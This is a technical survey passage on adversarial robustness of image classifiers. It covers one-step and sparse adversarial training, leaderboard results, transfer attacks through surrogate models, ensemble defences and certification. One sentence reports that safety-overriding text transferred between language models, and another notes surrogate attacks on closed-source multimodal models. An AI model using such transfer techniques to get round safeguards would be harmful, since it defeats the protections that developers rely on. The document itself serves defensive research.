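How soon the failure comes depends on the budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training methods on CIFAR-100 with a small convolutional network, PreAct ResNet-18. N-FGSM adds random noise to the image, then takes a single step. AAER penalises abnormal behaviour on the resulting examples. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack with equal training and test budgets.

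| L∞ limit | N-FGSM, one step | N-FGSM with AAER, one step | PGD, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 22.7% | 22.9% | 23.8% |
| 12/255 | 14.6% | 14.7% | 15.6% |
| 16/255 | 10.3% | 10.4% | 10.9% |
| 32/255 | 0.0% | 3.5% | 4.1% |

At the usual limit of 8/255, one-step training loses about one percentage point of robustness compared with multi-step training. At 32/255 it collapses, although even multi-step training produces little robustness at that limit. A developer can detect the collapse by running a multi-step attack on a few held-out images during training. Accuracy against the one-step attack can't reveal the collapse because it rises when the collapse happens.

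### Why one-step training fails against sparse attacks

Under an L0 limit, one-step training fails at budgets where multi-step training works well. Zhong and colleagues trained PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD, then tested it with Sparse-AutoAttack, allowing 20 changed pixels. Robust accuracy was 36.2% after training on twenty-step attacks and 0.0% after training on one-step attacks. With a TRADES loss, it was 61.7% and 31.0%, respectively.

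The failure looks different from the one under other norms. Starting from a random perturbation helps under L∞, L2 and L1, but not here. Clean accuracy also swings widely throughout training, even in the last phase, when the weights change slowly.

A one-step sparse attack could fail by choosing the wrong pixels or by changing the right ones by the wrong amount. Earlier work traced the L∞ and L2 failures to the amount, as in the curved example, so Zhong and colleagues scaled the one-step perturbations down by various factors and measured accuracy at each. Each row below is a model trained with a different limit on the number of changed pixels.

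| Pixels changed in training | No perturbation | 20% of it | 40% | 60% | All of it | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77.5% | 69.1% | 80.4% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| 40 | 70.2% | 64.3% | 79.8% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 0.0% |
| 120 | 32.5% | 24.5% | 41.5% | 65.2% | 67.6% | 0.0% |

The results are good evidence that the one-step attack picks the wrong pixels. If the problem were the amount of change, some smaller version of the perturbation should have fooled the first model on most images, but none brought its accuracy below 69.1%. Sparse-AutoAttack found a successful perturbation for every image, and the pixels it chose were substantially different. The amounts could still be part of the problem, because the test scaled all the changes by the same factor and didn't include a different colour for each pixel.

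The first model was also more accurate on fully perturbed images (90.4%) than on clean ones (77.5%). The attack uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the model may have learnt to predict the label from the pattern of changed pixels.

The standard remedies do little here because the attack picks the wrong pixels. Adaptive step sizes, for instance, change how far the attack moves each pixel but don't help it choose better ones. Letting the attack change more pixels during training improves its choice somewhat, since a larger set is more likely to include harmful pixels. But with 120 pixels, clean accuracy fell to 32.5% and robust accuracy stayed at zero.

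### Smoothing the loss

Zhong's team argues that a rough training loss makes the problem worse. A slight change in the weights can move the worst sparse perturbation to entirely different pixels, which abruptly changes the gradient for the weights. The team proves an upper bound on this change in the gradient, and the bound grows with the distance between the old and new perturbations.

That distance can be much larger for sparse perturbations. With the team's CIFAR-10 training budgets, the L2 distance between two allowed perturbations is at most 1 under an L2 limit of 0.5, about 3.5 under an L∞ limit of 8/255, and 6.9 under an L1 limit of 24. If 120 pixels can change, the distance can reach 26.8. A larger upper bound doesn't prove that the jumps are larger in practice, so the team also measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. The curvature was greater with even a single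 changed pixel than under the other three norms.

They smooth the loss in two ways. The first is to replace hard labels, which give all the probability to one class, with soft labels, which spread some of it over other classes. Self-adaptive training takes the soft label from a running average of the model's own earlier predictions, and TRADES takes it from the model's prediction on the clean image. The second is a trade-off loss,

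(1 − α) L(θ, x, y) + α max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y),

where α sets the weight of the attacked image. Lowering α shrinks the jump in the gradient, but it also gives robustness less weight. The team combined these methods with the random noise of N-FGSM. All the models in the next table trained on one-step attacks, and the figures are robust accuracies with 20 changed pixels.

| Added to training | Plain loss | Trade-off loss | TRADES | TRADES, also used in the attack |
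|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 2.6% | 31.0% | 55.4% |
| Noise | 0.3% | 17.5% | 46.9% | 55.9% |
| Self-adaptive soft labels | 29.3% | 30.3% | 61.4% | 59.4% |
| Both | 43.8% | 39.2% | 63.0% | 62.6% |

Soft labels contributed most of the improvement. On their own, they raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 29.3%, while the trade-off loss alone reached only 2.6% and still overfitted catastrophically. In the last column, the attack maximises the change in the model's output instead of the usual cross-entropy loss. This raised the robust accuracy of TRADES by 24.4 percentage points before the other methods were added. The output-change loss may lead the one-step attack to better pixels, in which case smoothing is only part of the explanation.

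The team calls the best combination Fast-LS-l₀. It compares well with twenty-step training:

| Training | Time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty steps, plain loss | 5 h 16 min | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| Twenty steps, TRADES | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 61.7% |
| Twenty steps, TRADES, soft labels and noise | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 65.5% |
| One step, Fast-LS-l₀ | 50 min | 82.5% | 63.0% |

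The one-step model took less than a sixth as long to train as the most robust twenty-step model, and its robust accuracy was within 2.5 points of that model's. Its robust accuracy was 1.3 points higher than that of twenty-step TRADES, but its clean accuracy was 7.3 points lower. Many developers would therefore still prefer TRADES, even though it is slower.

The one-step model's robustness also seems to depend less on masked gradients. It kept about 67% accuracy under Sparse-PGD and 65.4% under random search. The gap was far larger for the twenty-step model with the plain loss in the earlier comparison of sparse attacks.

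### Current robust accuracy

Researchers compare defended models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists its best entries. On CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255, the top model has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the top model has 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, but later work hasn't raised the CIFAR-10 record much. Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% with a large transformer, and *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review published in October 2026, still lists a 2024 model with 74% as the state of the art.

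Both top entries use *MeanSparse* (2024), a method applied after adversarial training that suppresses small variations of the network's internal features around their averages. The paper also tests an attack designed to get around it. On a small CIFAR-10 network, that attack lowered accuracy more than ordinary PGD did, though the network still did better than it had without the method. Part of the record may therefore reflect an attack that doesn't suit the defence.

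Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report a higher robust accuracy, 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from a network of coupled oscillators with no adversarial training. The network's internal state starts at random, so the team used a version of AutoAttack for randomised models and warns against comparing the result directly with leaderboard figures. RobustBench excludes defences that depend on randomness when the model is in use, because stronger, tailored attacks have often broken them. The result also seems fragile, since changing the dimension of the oscillators from 2 to 4 sharply reduced robust accuracy.

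### Synthetic images and computing power

Most of the recent progress on CIFAR-10 has come from training on more images. Adversarial training tends to overfit, meaning that robust accuracy on new images starts to fall while the training loss is still improving. Developers now supplement the 50,000 real training images with millions from a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into pictures step by step. The generator can learn from the same 50,000 images, so this needs no further real data.

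Wu's team varied the share of synthetic images while keeping the network and training length the same. They measured robust accuracy with forty-step PGD, which gives slightly higher figures than AutoAttack.

| Synthetic share | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Synthetic images raised both accuracies by about 17 points, and the model needed almost no real images beyond those used to train the generator. Transformers are especially likely to benefit from the extra images because they easily overfit small data sets.

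Huang and colleagues trained classifiers to make their internal features resemble those of a diffusion model, which can also generate synthetic training images. Without synthetic images, this raised the robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network from 55.3% to 57.7%. With 50 million synthetic images, a transformer improved only from 71.3% to 72.0%, so the benefits of the two uses partly overlap.

Further gains by scale alone look very expensive. The 74% model came from Bartoldson's team, who trained it on 300 million synthetic images with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. To predict the effect of more computation, they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million images and fitted the formula

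loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of images, and E the loss that remains however large both become. A, B, a and b are fitted to the results, as is E, and both B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations. That is a billion times the computation behind the 74% model, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond anything the team trained.

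Bartoldson and colleagues found some support for the 90% ceiling in a small study. People also scored about 90% on images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the team's best model, because roughly one image in ten no longer fitted its original label. So a limit of 8/255 doesn't always preserve the label, at least when the attack targets a very robust model. If this estimate is right, a model could get a perfect score on the benchmark only by giving some answers that people consider wrong.

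### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without the accuracy of a comparable ordinary model, so readers can't tell how much the defence lowered it. Bunzel made that comparison for 186 models on RobustBench in July 2026. The losses below are averages in percentage points.

| Test | Models | Average clean accuracy | Loss against the best ordinary model | Loss against the same or a similar architecture |
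|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the best ordinary model shows how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing a robust model. It overstates the effect of adversarial training, because the best ordinary models often have better architectures or were trained on enormous private collections of images. The last column comes closer to that effect, but Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture of 94 models and used a related one. Restricting the comparison to exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 accuracy loss to 14.0 points and hardly changes the other losses. Even an exact match isn't a controlled experiment, since the robust model may have trained for longer or on synthetic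 images, which would hide part of the loss of accuracy from adversarial training.

Whether the loss of accuracy on clean images is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 model classifies 99.5% of clean images correctly and gets every attacked image wrong, and that all errors are equally harmful. The leaderboard's best model is 5.9 points less accurate on clean images and 75.3 points more accurate on attacked ones. It makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than 5.9 / (5.9 + 75.3), or about 7%, of the images. The same calculation for ImageNet gives about 16%. The threshold is lower where a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake, as it might in a malware filter.

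### Robustness to other norms

Training against one norm gives some protection against others, but usually less than training against them directly. Huang's team trained CIFAR-10 models against L∞ attacks and those of earlier researchers provide a baseline for testing the same approach under an L2 limit:

| Network trained against L∞ attacks | Synthetic images | L∞ 8/255 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
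| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 55.3% | 62.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 70.7% | 69.8% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.3% | 72.0% |

WideResNets are convolutional networks with unusually wide layers, and ViT-B/2 is a transformer. Robust accuracy rose by 16 points under L∞ and by 10 under L2 from the first row to the last. A larger transformer that Wu's team trained directly against L2 attacks reached 86.1% under the same L2 limit, about 14 points more than ViT-B/2.

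Improvements under the trained norm don't always extend to other norms. Between the second and third rows, L∞ accuracy rose by 3.4 points and L2 accuracy fell slightly. On ImageNet, adding synthetic images raised one transformer's accuracy from 51.6% to 54.9% at an L∞ limit of 4/255, but lowered it from 53.3% to 50.8% at an L2 limit of 2.0.

L∞ training protects much less against sparse changes. In the comparison of sparse attacks above, a CIFAR-10 model trained against L∞ attacks kept only 8.5% accuracy when random search could change 20 pixels. The first-order formula suggests a reason. L∞ training moves each feature by at most 8/255, so it penalises a large derivative only for the effect of a change that small. A sparse attack can move the feature across its whole range, up to 32 times as far. A model can therefore rely heavily on a few features without raising its L∞ training loss much.

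A developer who needs protection under several norms can attack each image under all of them and train on the most damaging result, which multiplies the computation needed for the attack by the number of norms. Training this way can also reduce accuracy under a single norm. The jointly trained CIFAR-10 model that Scionis and colleagues tested did worse at the usual L2 limit than a model trained against L∞ attacks alone.

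## Surrogate models in attack and defence

An attacker who can't see a model's weights can't compute its input gradient, but can compute the gradient of another model that does the same task, called a surrogate model. The attacker makes adversarial examples for the surrogate and sends them to the target. Examples that also fool the target are said to transfer. Szegedy and colleagues reported transfer between networks in 2013. Defenders use surrogates too, to produce training data and to test models whose own gradients are useless.

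### Why examples transfer

Suppose the attacker has an L2 budget of ε. The best small step against the surrogate follows the surrogate's gradient, ĝ. If the target's gradient at the same input is g, the target's loss rises by about

ε · (ĝ·g) / ‖ĝ‖₂ = ε · cos φ · ‖g‖₂,

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with the target's weights could raise the loss by ε‖g‖₂, so the surrogate delivers a fraction cos φ of the white-box effect. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive this formula. The fraction doesn't have to be large. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the gradient, so a surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 is already about five times as effective as noise of the same length.

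The choice of norm affects how much of the attack transfers to the target. Suppose the target gradient is (0.5, −2, 0.1, 1), as before, the surrogate gradient is (1.5, −1, −0.2, 0.8) and ε = 0.1. The two gradients have the same sign for three of the four features, but the largest component by magnitude is the second in the target gradient and the first in the surrogate gradient.

| Limit | Rise in the target's loss, using its own gradient | Using the surrogate's gradient | Share kept |
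|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.36 | 0.34 | 94% |
| L2 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 78% |
| L1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 25% |

The L∞ attack needs only the signs, while the L1 attack puts its whole budget on the surrogate's favourite feature.

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, training targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 digits. The better the gradients aligned, the closer the transferred attack came to the white-box one. Simple, strongly regularised surrogates worked best on average, even when the attacker had only a fifth of the data. A complex model's loss has bumps that depend on the particular training sample, and an attack can get stuck on a bump that the target doesn't have. Using the full perturbation budget also works better than stopping at the smallest change that fools the surrogate, because the target's decision boundary may lie slightly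 further away.

Gradients align partly because models trained on similar data come to rely on similar features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studied models that store overlapping features. It varied how the features in the data were correlated, then tested whether attacks on one model transferred to another with a different random seed. Attacks transferred 98% of the time when all the features were correlated, 33% when they were correlated in pairs and 5% when they were uncorrelated. Presumably the correlations lead independent models towards the same internal arrangement. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found a similar pattern in working systems. For one attack, transfer depended more on whether two detectors had the same underlying network, and for another, more on whether they shared pretraining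 and training data. The study did not measure gradients, so connecting its results to gradient alignment is an interpretation.

Adversarially trained models can be especially good surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) attributes this to their reliance on whole objects rather than local textures, since many other models use those features too. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ImageNet-style photographs at an L∞ limit of 16/255. Images made with projected gradient descent (PGD) on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled two other ordinary networks, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, in 8.8% and 3.0% of cases, while those made with PGD on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled the same two in 68.0% and 71.4%. The surrogates differ in architecture as well as training, and the team suspects that changes this large degrade the image for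 any model.

### When transfer fails

Much of the reported success of transfer depends on a large perturbation limit. The strongest transfer attack that Wang and colleagues tried, OPS, computes gradients on altered copies of the image. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled three other ordinary networks on an average of 71.9% of images at a limit of 16/255, but only 14.3% at 4/255. At the smaller limit it still fooled the ResNet-50 itself on 96.4% of images, so the drop was due to poor transfer. Making the other networks predict a particular wrong label is harder, with an average success rate of 11.7% even at 16/255.

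**Architecture.** *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2023) compared the gradients of several image classifiers and found that similar architectures had more similar gradients. Gradients differed most between convolutional networks and vision transformers, and attacks transferred worst between them.

Adversarial examples can transfer poorly between models that share an architecture but were trained differently. In Wang's tests, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images, and examples made on the adversarially trained model fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%.

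An attack that ignores a preprocessing step can fail even when the attacker used the target classifier itself. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, PGD fooled a ResNet-50 without preprocessing on every image. Its success rate fell to 19.4% when Wang's team first compressed the altered images heavily as JPEGs, and to 6.0% when DiffPure, a diffusion model that removes perturbations, cleaned them instead.

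Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, have no gradient, so Demontis and colleagues built their attacks on other classifiers and then used them on the forests. This worked well on images of digits, where the attacks changed many pixels. One tree checked whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that changes nearly every pixel will probably cross such a threshold somewhere in each tree. In tests on Android malware detectors, the attacks could add at most 30 of 5,000 yes-or-no features to a program. The forests were much more robust to these attacks because a few changes rarely affect every tree.

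Transfer can also fail for less obvious reasons. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes work in which text that overrides one language model's safety training also worked on other models, but researchers couldn't get images that did this to transfer between certain vision-language models.

An attacker can reduce the risk by attacking several surrogates at once, so that features specific to one model count for less. Chen and colleagues give more weight to surrogates whose gradients also help fool the others, and drop pixels where the gradients disagree. On CIFAR-10, with two convolutional networks and two transformers as surrogates, their method beat an earlier ensemble attack by more than 15% on average. Attackers now use surrogate ensembles against commercial models that accept images and text. According to *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable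 Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), the part of the gradient specific to the surrogate lies mostly in fine, rapidly varying detail.

### Defences built with stand-in models

A surrogate defence is one that a developer builds or tests with stand-in models. The name covers practices that have little else in common:

- computing training examples on other, fixed models;
- training an ensemble whose members' gradients disagree, so that an example made for one member is less likely to fool the rest;
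- testing a model that has no usable gradient by attacking a differentiable stand-in.

Only the first two are meant to make a model harder to fool. The last is a way to find out whether it is.

### Ensemble adversarial training

In 2017, adversarial training on ImageNet usually used one-step attacks, because multi-step attacks took too much computation. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could make a network's gradient misleading without making the network robust, much as in catastrophic overfitting. An Inception v3 network trained this way misclassified 26.6% of images under a one-step attack using its own gradient, but 36.3% when the adversarial examples came from an undefended Inception v4. When the white-box attack took a small random step before computing the gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8%.

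The model's weights affect both its answers and the strength of the attack it trains on, so training can lower the loss by weakening the attack. Tramèr's team separated the two:

1. Train a few ordinary models and freeze their weights.
2. For each batch, choose at random either the new model or a frozen one as the source.
3. Compute a one-step attack on the source, aimed at the label it considers least likely, and replace half the batch with the results.
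4. Update only the new model's weights, using the true labels.

The model being trained can't weaken adversarial examples that come from a frozen model. The developer can also compute the frozen models' gradients in advance, but training took more passes through the data to converge.

The team tested the networks with an L∞ limit of 16/256. The last column gives the highest error from any of 20 attacks transferred from models not used in training.

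| Network and training | Clean error | One-step white-box attack | Strongest transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, with two frozen models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, with three frozen models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
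| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, with two frozen models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Training on examples from frozen models reduced the error under transferred attacks by about seven percentage points compared with one-step training. Adding a third frozen model hardly helped, which supports the paper's explanation that generating examples separately from the model being trained matters more than the variety of examples. The white-box results make all the defended networks look more robust than they are. Training with frozen models did about as badly as one-step training against the attack with a random first step and against multi-step attacks.

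The Inception ResNet v2 model ranked first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. It scored 95.3% on an easy set of images, compared with 97.9% on clean versions. Tramèr's team then published the weights, and most of the leading final entries built on them. One of these entries, which altered images at random before passing them to the model, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack, including attacks aimed at the published weights. The overall winner used a different method, and its accuracy fell to 11.8% against the attack that was most effective on it.

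The team's theoretical guarantee covers future attacks only if they are not much stronger than the ones used in training. In 2017, multi-step attacks transferred poorly, so the strongest transferred attack was the fast gradient sign method. Attackers soon found multi-step methods that transfer well. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports that a momentum attack computed on four ordinary networks succeeded 91.3%, 90.1% and 86.6% of the time against three networks with the same names as the 2017 models. The tests may differ in images and budget, but these rates are too far above the earlier error rates of 27% to 34% for the original protection to have fully held.

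### Diversity training

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, work on the gradients directly. If a perturbation that raises one member's loss doesn't raise the others', it is less likely to fool the ensemble. They add a penalty to the members' average loss:

0.5 · log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b)),

where the sum runs over every pair of members and gₐ and g_b are their input gradients. The pair with the most similar gradients contributes most. Each training step computes every member's input gradient, then the cosines and the penalty, and backpropagates the total to all the weights. The networks use leaky ReLU units, which pass on a small gradient even when their input is negative, because ordinary ReLU units would set many entries of the input gradient to zero.

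The average pairwise cosine between N gradients can't fall below −1/(N − 1), which is −1 (opposite directions) for two gradients and −0.25 for five. At that minimum, five gradients of equal length would cancel exactly. A white-box attack on the average loss would then start from a zero gradient at the original image, even if each ensemble member had adversarial examples nearby. A strong enough penalty could therefore produce gradient masking.

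The table shows results for ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. Each accuracy under attack is the lowest across five attacks transferred from another five-member ensemble, with perturbations limited to an L∞ norm of ε.

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| Diversity training | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Examples from a frozen model | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
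| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

Diversity training protected models less than training on adversarial examples from a frozen model, and it reduced clean accuracy more. Combining the two improved protection, especially at the larger budget. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested accuracy only under transferred attacks and left the use of diverse ensembles as surrogates to future work. An attacker who knew about the defence could train such an ensemble. *TRS* (2021), a later ensemble method, encourages smooth models as well as diverse gradients, because gradients that differ at one point may align a short distance away.

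### Attacking through a differentiable stand-in

Some defences process an image with a step that has no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression, or that takes too much memory to backpropagate through. In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a tester treats this step in the backward pass as if it left the image unchanged, so its derivative is 1. The tester can instead replace the step with a similar, differentiable one and use the replacement's real gradient.

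Wang and colleagues compared these options on eight purifiers, which clean an image before a classifier sees it. Their surrogate was a small diffusion purifier with three cleaning steps. Because it adds random noise, they averaged the loss over five runs. The table gives attack success at 4/255. Its averages cover only the eight purifiers, whereas the team's own averages also include the undefended classifier.

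| Purifier under test | Attack ignores purification | Derivative taken as 1 | Gradient through the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 31.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| Average of eight | 16.5% | 47.6% | 79.5% |

Treating the derivative as 1 works reasonably well for filters, which change an image little, but fails for diffusion purifiers, which change it a lot. The stand-in also has to be strong enough. When a Gaussian filter stood in for DiffPure, the attack succeeded on only 7.8% of images. A tester who stopped there would have called DiffPure robust, but a failed attack may only mean that the stand-in was a poor match. A successful attack through a stand-in does prove that adversarial examples exist.

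### The argument from limited access

Ensemble adversarial training and diversity training both rest on an argument about what real attackers can do:

1. Outsiders can't get the weights of a deployed model.
2. Without the weights, they have to rely on transfer.
3. Training on transferred examples, or for disagreement between gradients, blocks transfer.

If all three premises hold, a developer can protect a deployed model without making it robust to white-box attacks, which is much harder.

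The first premise is reasonable for a model that runs only on its owner's servers. It fails when the owner publishes the weights, as Tramèr's team did, or when someone leaks them. It can also fail in part, because developers often adapt a public model to their own task, and the deepfake study found that shared pretraining was strongly associated with transfer. In Wang's purifier tests, every system used the same ResNet-50 classifier, so the success rates apply to an attacker who knows the classifier and lacks only the purifier.

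Queries undermine the second premise. An attacker who sees a model's scores can estimate its gradient by changing each feature slightly up and down, which takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 300,000 for a 224 by 224 photograph. Sparse-RS, the random search described earlier, needs far fewer against undefended models because it doesn't estimate a gradient. If the model returns only labels, the attacker can use them to label data and train a better surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge query attacks but did not test their defence against them. The premise is more likely to hold for a model inside a larger machine, such as a car, where an outsider may have no way to submit inputs and read the answers. A service can also limit queries, which slows these attacks but doesn't rule them out.

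The third premise is true of the attacks the developer trained on and others like them, as the 2017 results show, but stronger transfer attacks later succeeded. Attackers can also adapt to the defence itself. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked a detector that compares a model's predictions on an image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. The detector's designers had reported 99.74% accuracy against attacks that ignored it. The 2017 team built each kind of processing into the attack and fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier on every image. Reducing the colours raised the average L2 change needed from 0.214 to 0.945, and smoothing didn't raise it. Combining the two was not much stronger than reducing the colours alone. These attackers had the model's weights, and the study didn't cover ensemble adversarial training or diversity training, so it doesn't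 refute either one. It does show why testing a defence with attacks that ignore it gives little evidence of how well it resists attackers who know of it.

An attacker without the weights can adapt by giving the surrogate the same kind of defence. Wang's team did this and concluded that breaking one defence can expose the whole family. The evidence is strong for purifiers but weaker for adversarially trained classifiers. Among four such classifiers at 4/255, PGD examples transferred on an average of 5.8% of images, compared with 30.2% when the attacker had the target's weights. The team recommends making defences sensitive to different things and suggests, without having tested the idea, decoupling their gradients, much as diversity training tried to do in 2019.

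Ordinary adversarial training already blocks much of the transfer from undefended surrogates. OPS examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled Wang's adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 2.2% of images at 4/255, and that protection doesn't depend on keeping the weights secret. The remaining advantage of a defence aimed only at transfer is that it reduces accuracy on clean images less. Ensemble adversarial training raised the clean error of Inception ResNet v2 by 0.6 percentage points, far less than the average accuracy loss of the robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's survey. Such a defence may suit a developer whose attackers really can't query the model or obtain its weights, provided the developer keeps testing against newer transfer attacks.

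## Measuring robustness with attacks

A successful attack is easy to verify by running the model on the altered input and checking that the answer is wrong and the perturbation is within the budget. If the true label hasn't changed, this proves that an adversarial example exists for the original input. A failed attack doesn't prove that none exists, because another attack, or the same one with more steps, might succeed.

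Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack fools it on 350 of those. Its measured robust accuracy is 55%. The true value can't be higher, because the model is known to fail on 450 images, but it could be as low as 0%. Any robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound, so further testing can lower it but not raise it.

A tester can sometimes reject a model early, because further attack queries can only lower its accuracy curve. Scionis and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 model with 4,000 queries per image under L∞ and found that its curve already lay below that of a leading model tested with 12,000. Another 8,000 queries could not have changed that ranking. The ranking holds only for this set of attacks, because a better attack could also lower the leading model's curve, perhaps by more.

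### Proofs and probabilities

Certified robustness gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer for a particular input. If a developer can certify 300 of the 1,000 images above, the true robust accuracy lies between 30% and 55%. The 250 images that survived the attacks but have no certificate are undecided.

One way to certify an input is to track the range of values that each part of the network can take. If x₁ can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, a unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂ must output something between 0.5 and 1.1. The developer repeats this layer by layer. The input is certified if the true label's lowest possible score beats every other label's highest possible score. The ranges usually become too wide over successive layers, so the method fails to certify many robust inputs.

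Randomised smoothing, which works for networks of any size, classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, no perturbation with an L2 length below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, this limit is 0.32. The guarantee applies only to the voting procedure, not to the network on its own. It holds only with a chosen level of confidence, because the developer estimates p from a sample.

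Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a model stays correct when the perturbation is random. It measures something different from robust accuracy and is neither an upper nor a lower bound on it. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models by both measures. The table gives its results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with noise drawn evenly from a range around each colour value.

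| Training | Clean accuracy | Still correct, noise up to 0.03 | Still correct, noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| On uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

The model trained on noise almost never fails under small random changes, yet AutoAttack finds an adversarial example for every image.

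Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", but this depends on which images are counted. The two noise columns count only images that the model classified correctly without noise, whereas the AutoAttack column counts all test images. Multiplying the noise results by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly both before and after the noise. With noise up to 0.03, that share is 93.3% for the noise-trained model and 83.5% for the adversarially trained one. With noise up to 0.12, the adversarially trained model does better, at 79.5% against 66.4%. Someone who expects only slight sensor noise and no attacker would do better with the noise-trained model.

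### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking makes the upper bound far too high. Its causes, described in earlier sections, include saturated outputs, processing steps without a derivative, and a loss that curves sharply around the training data. A tester who doesn't know the cause can still look for signs of masking.

A result is suspicious if a one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack with the same perturbation budget. The many-step attack searches the same set of perturbed inputs, so it should do at least as well unless the gradients it follows are misleading.

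Gradient-free attacks shouldn't beat gradient attacks by much either, because they have less information. Zhong and Liu trained a CIFAR-10 model on sparse perturbations with the TRADES loss. It kept 81.7% and 84.6% accuracy under the two versions of Sparse-PGD, but only 61.8% under random search. The forecasting model TimeMoE shows the same symptom, since SimBA damaged it more than PGD did.

Accuracy should also fall to zero under an unlimited budget, and if it doesn't, the attack isn't working.

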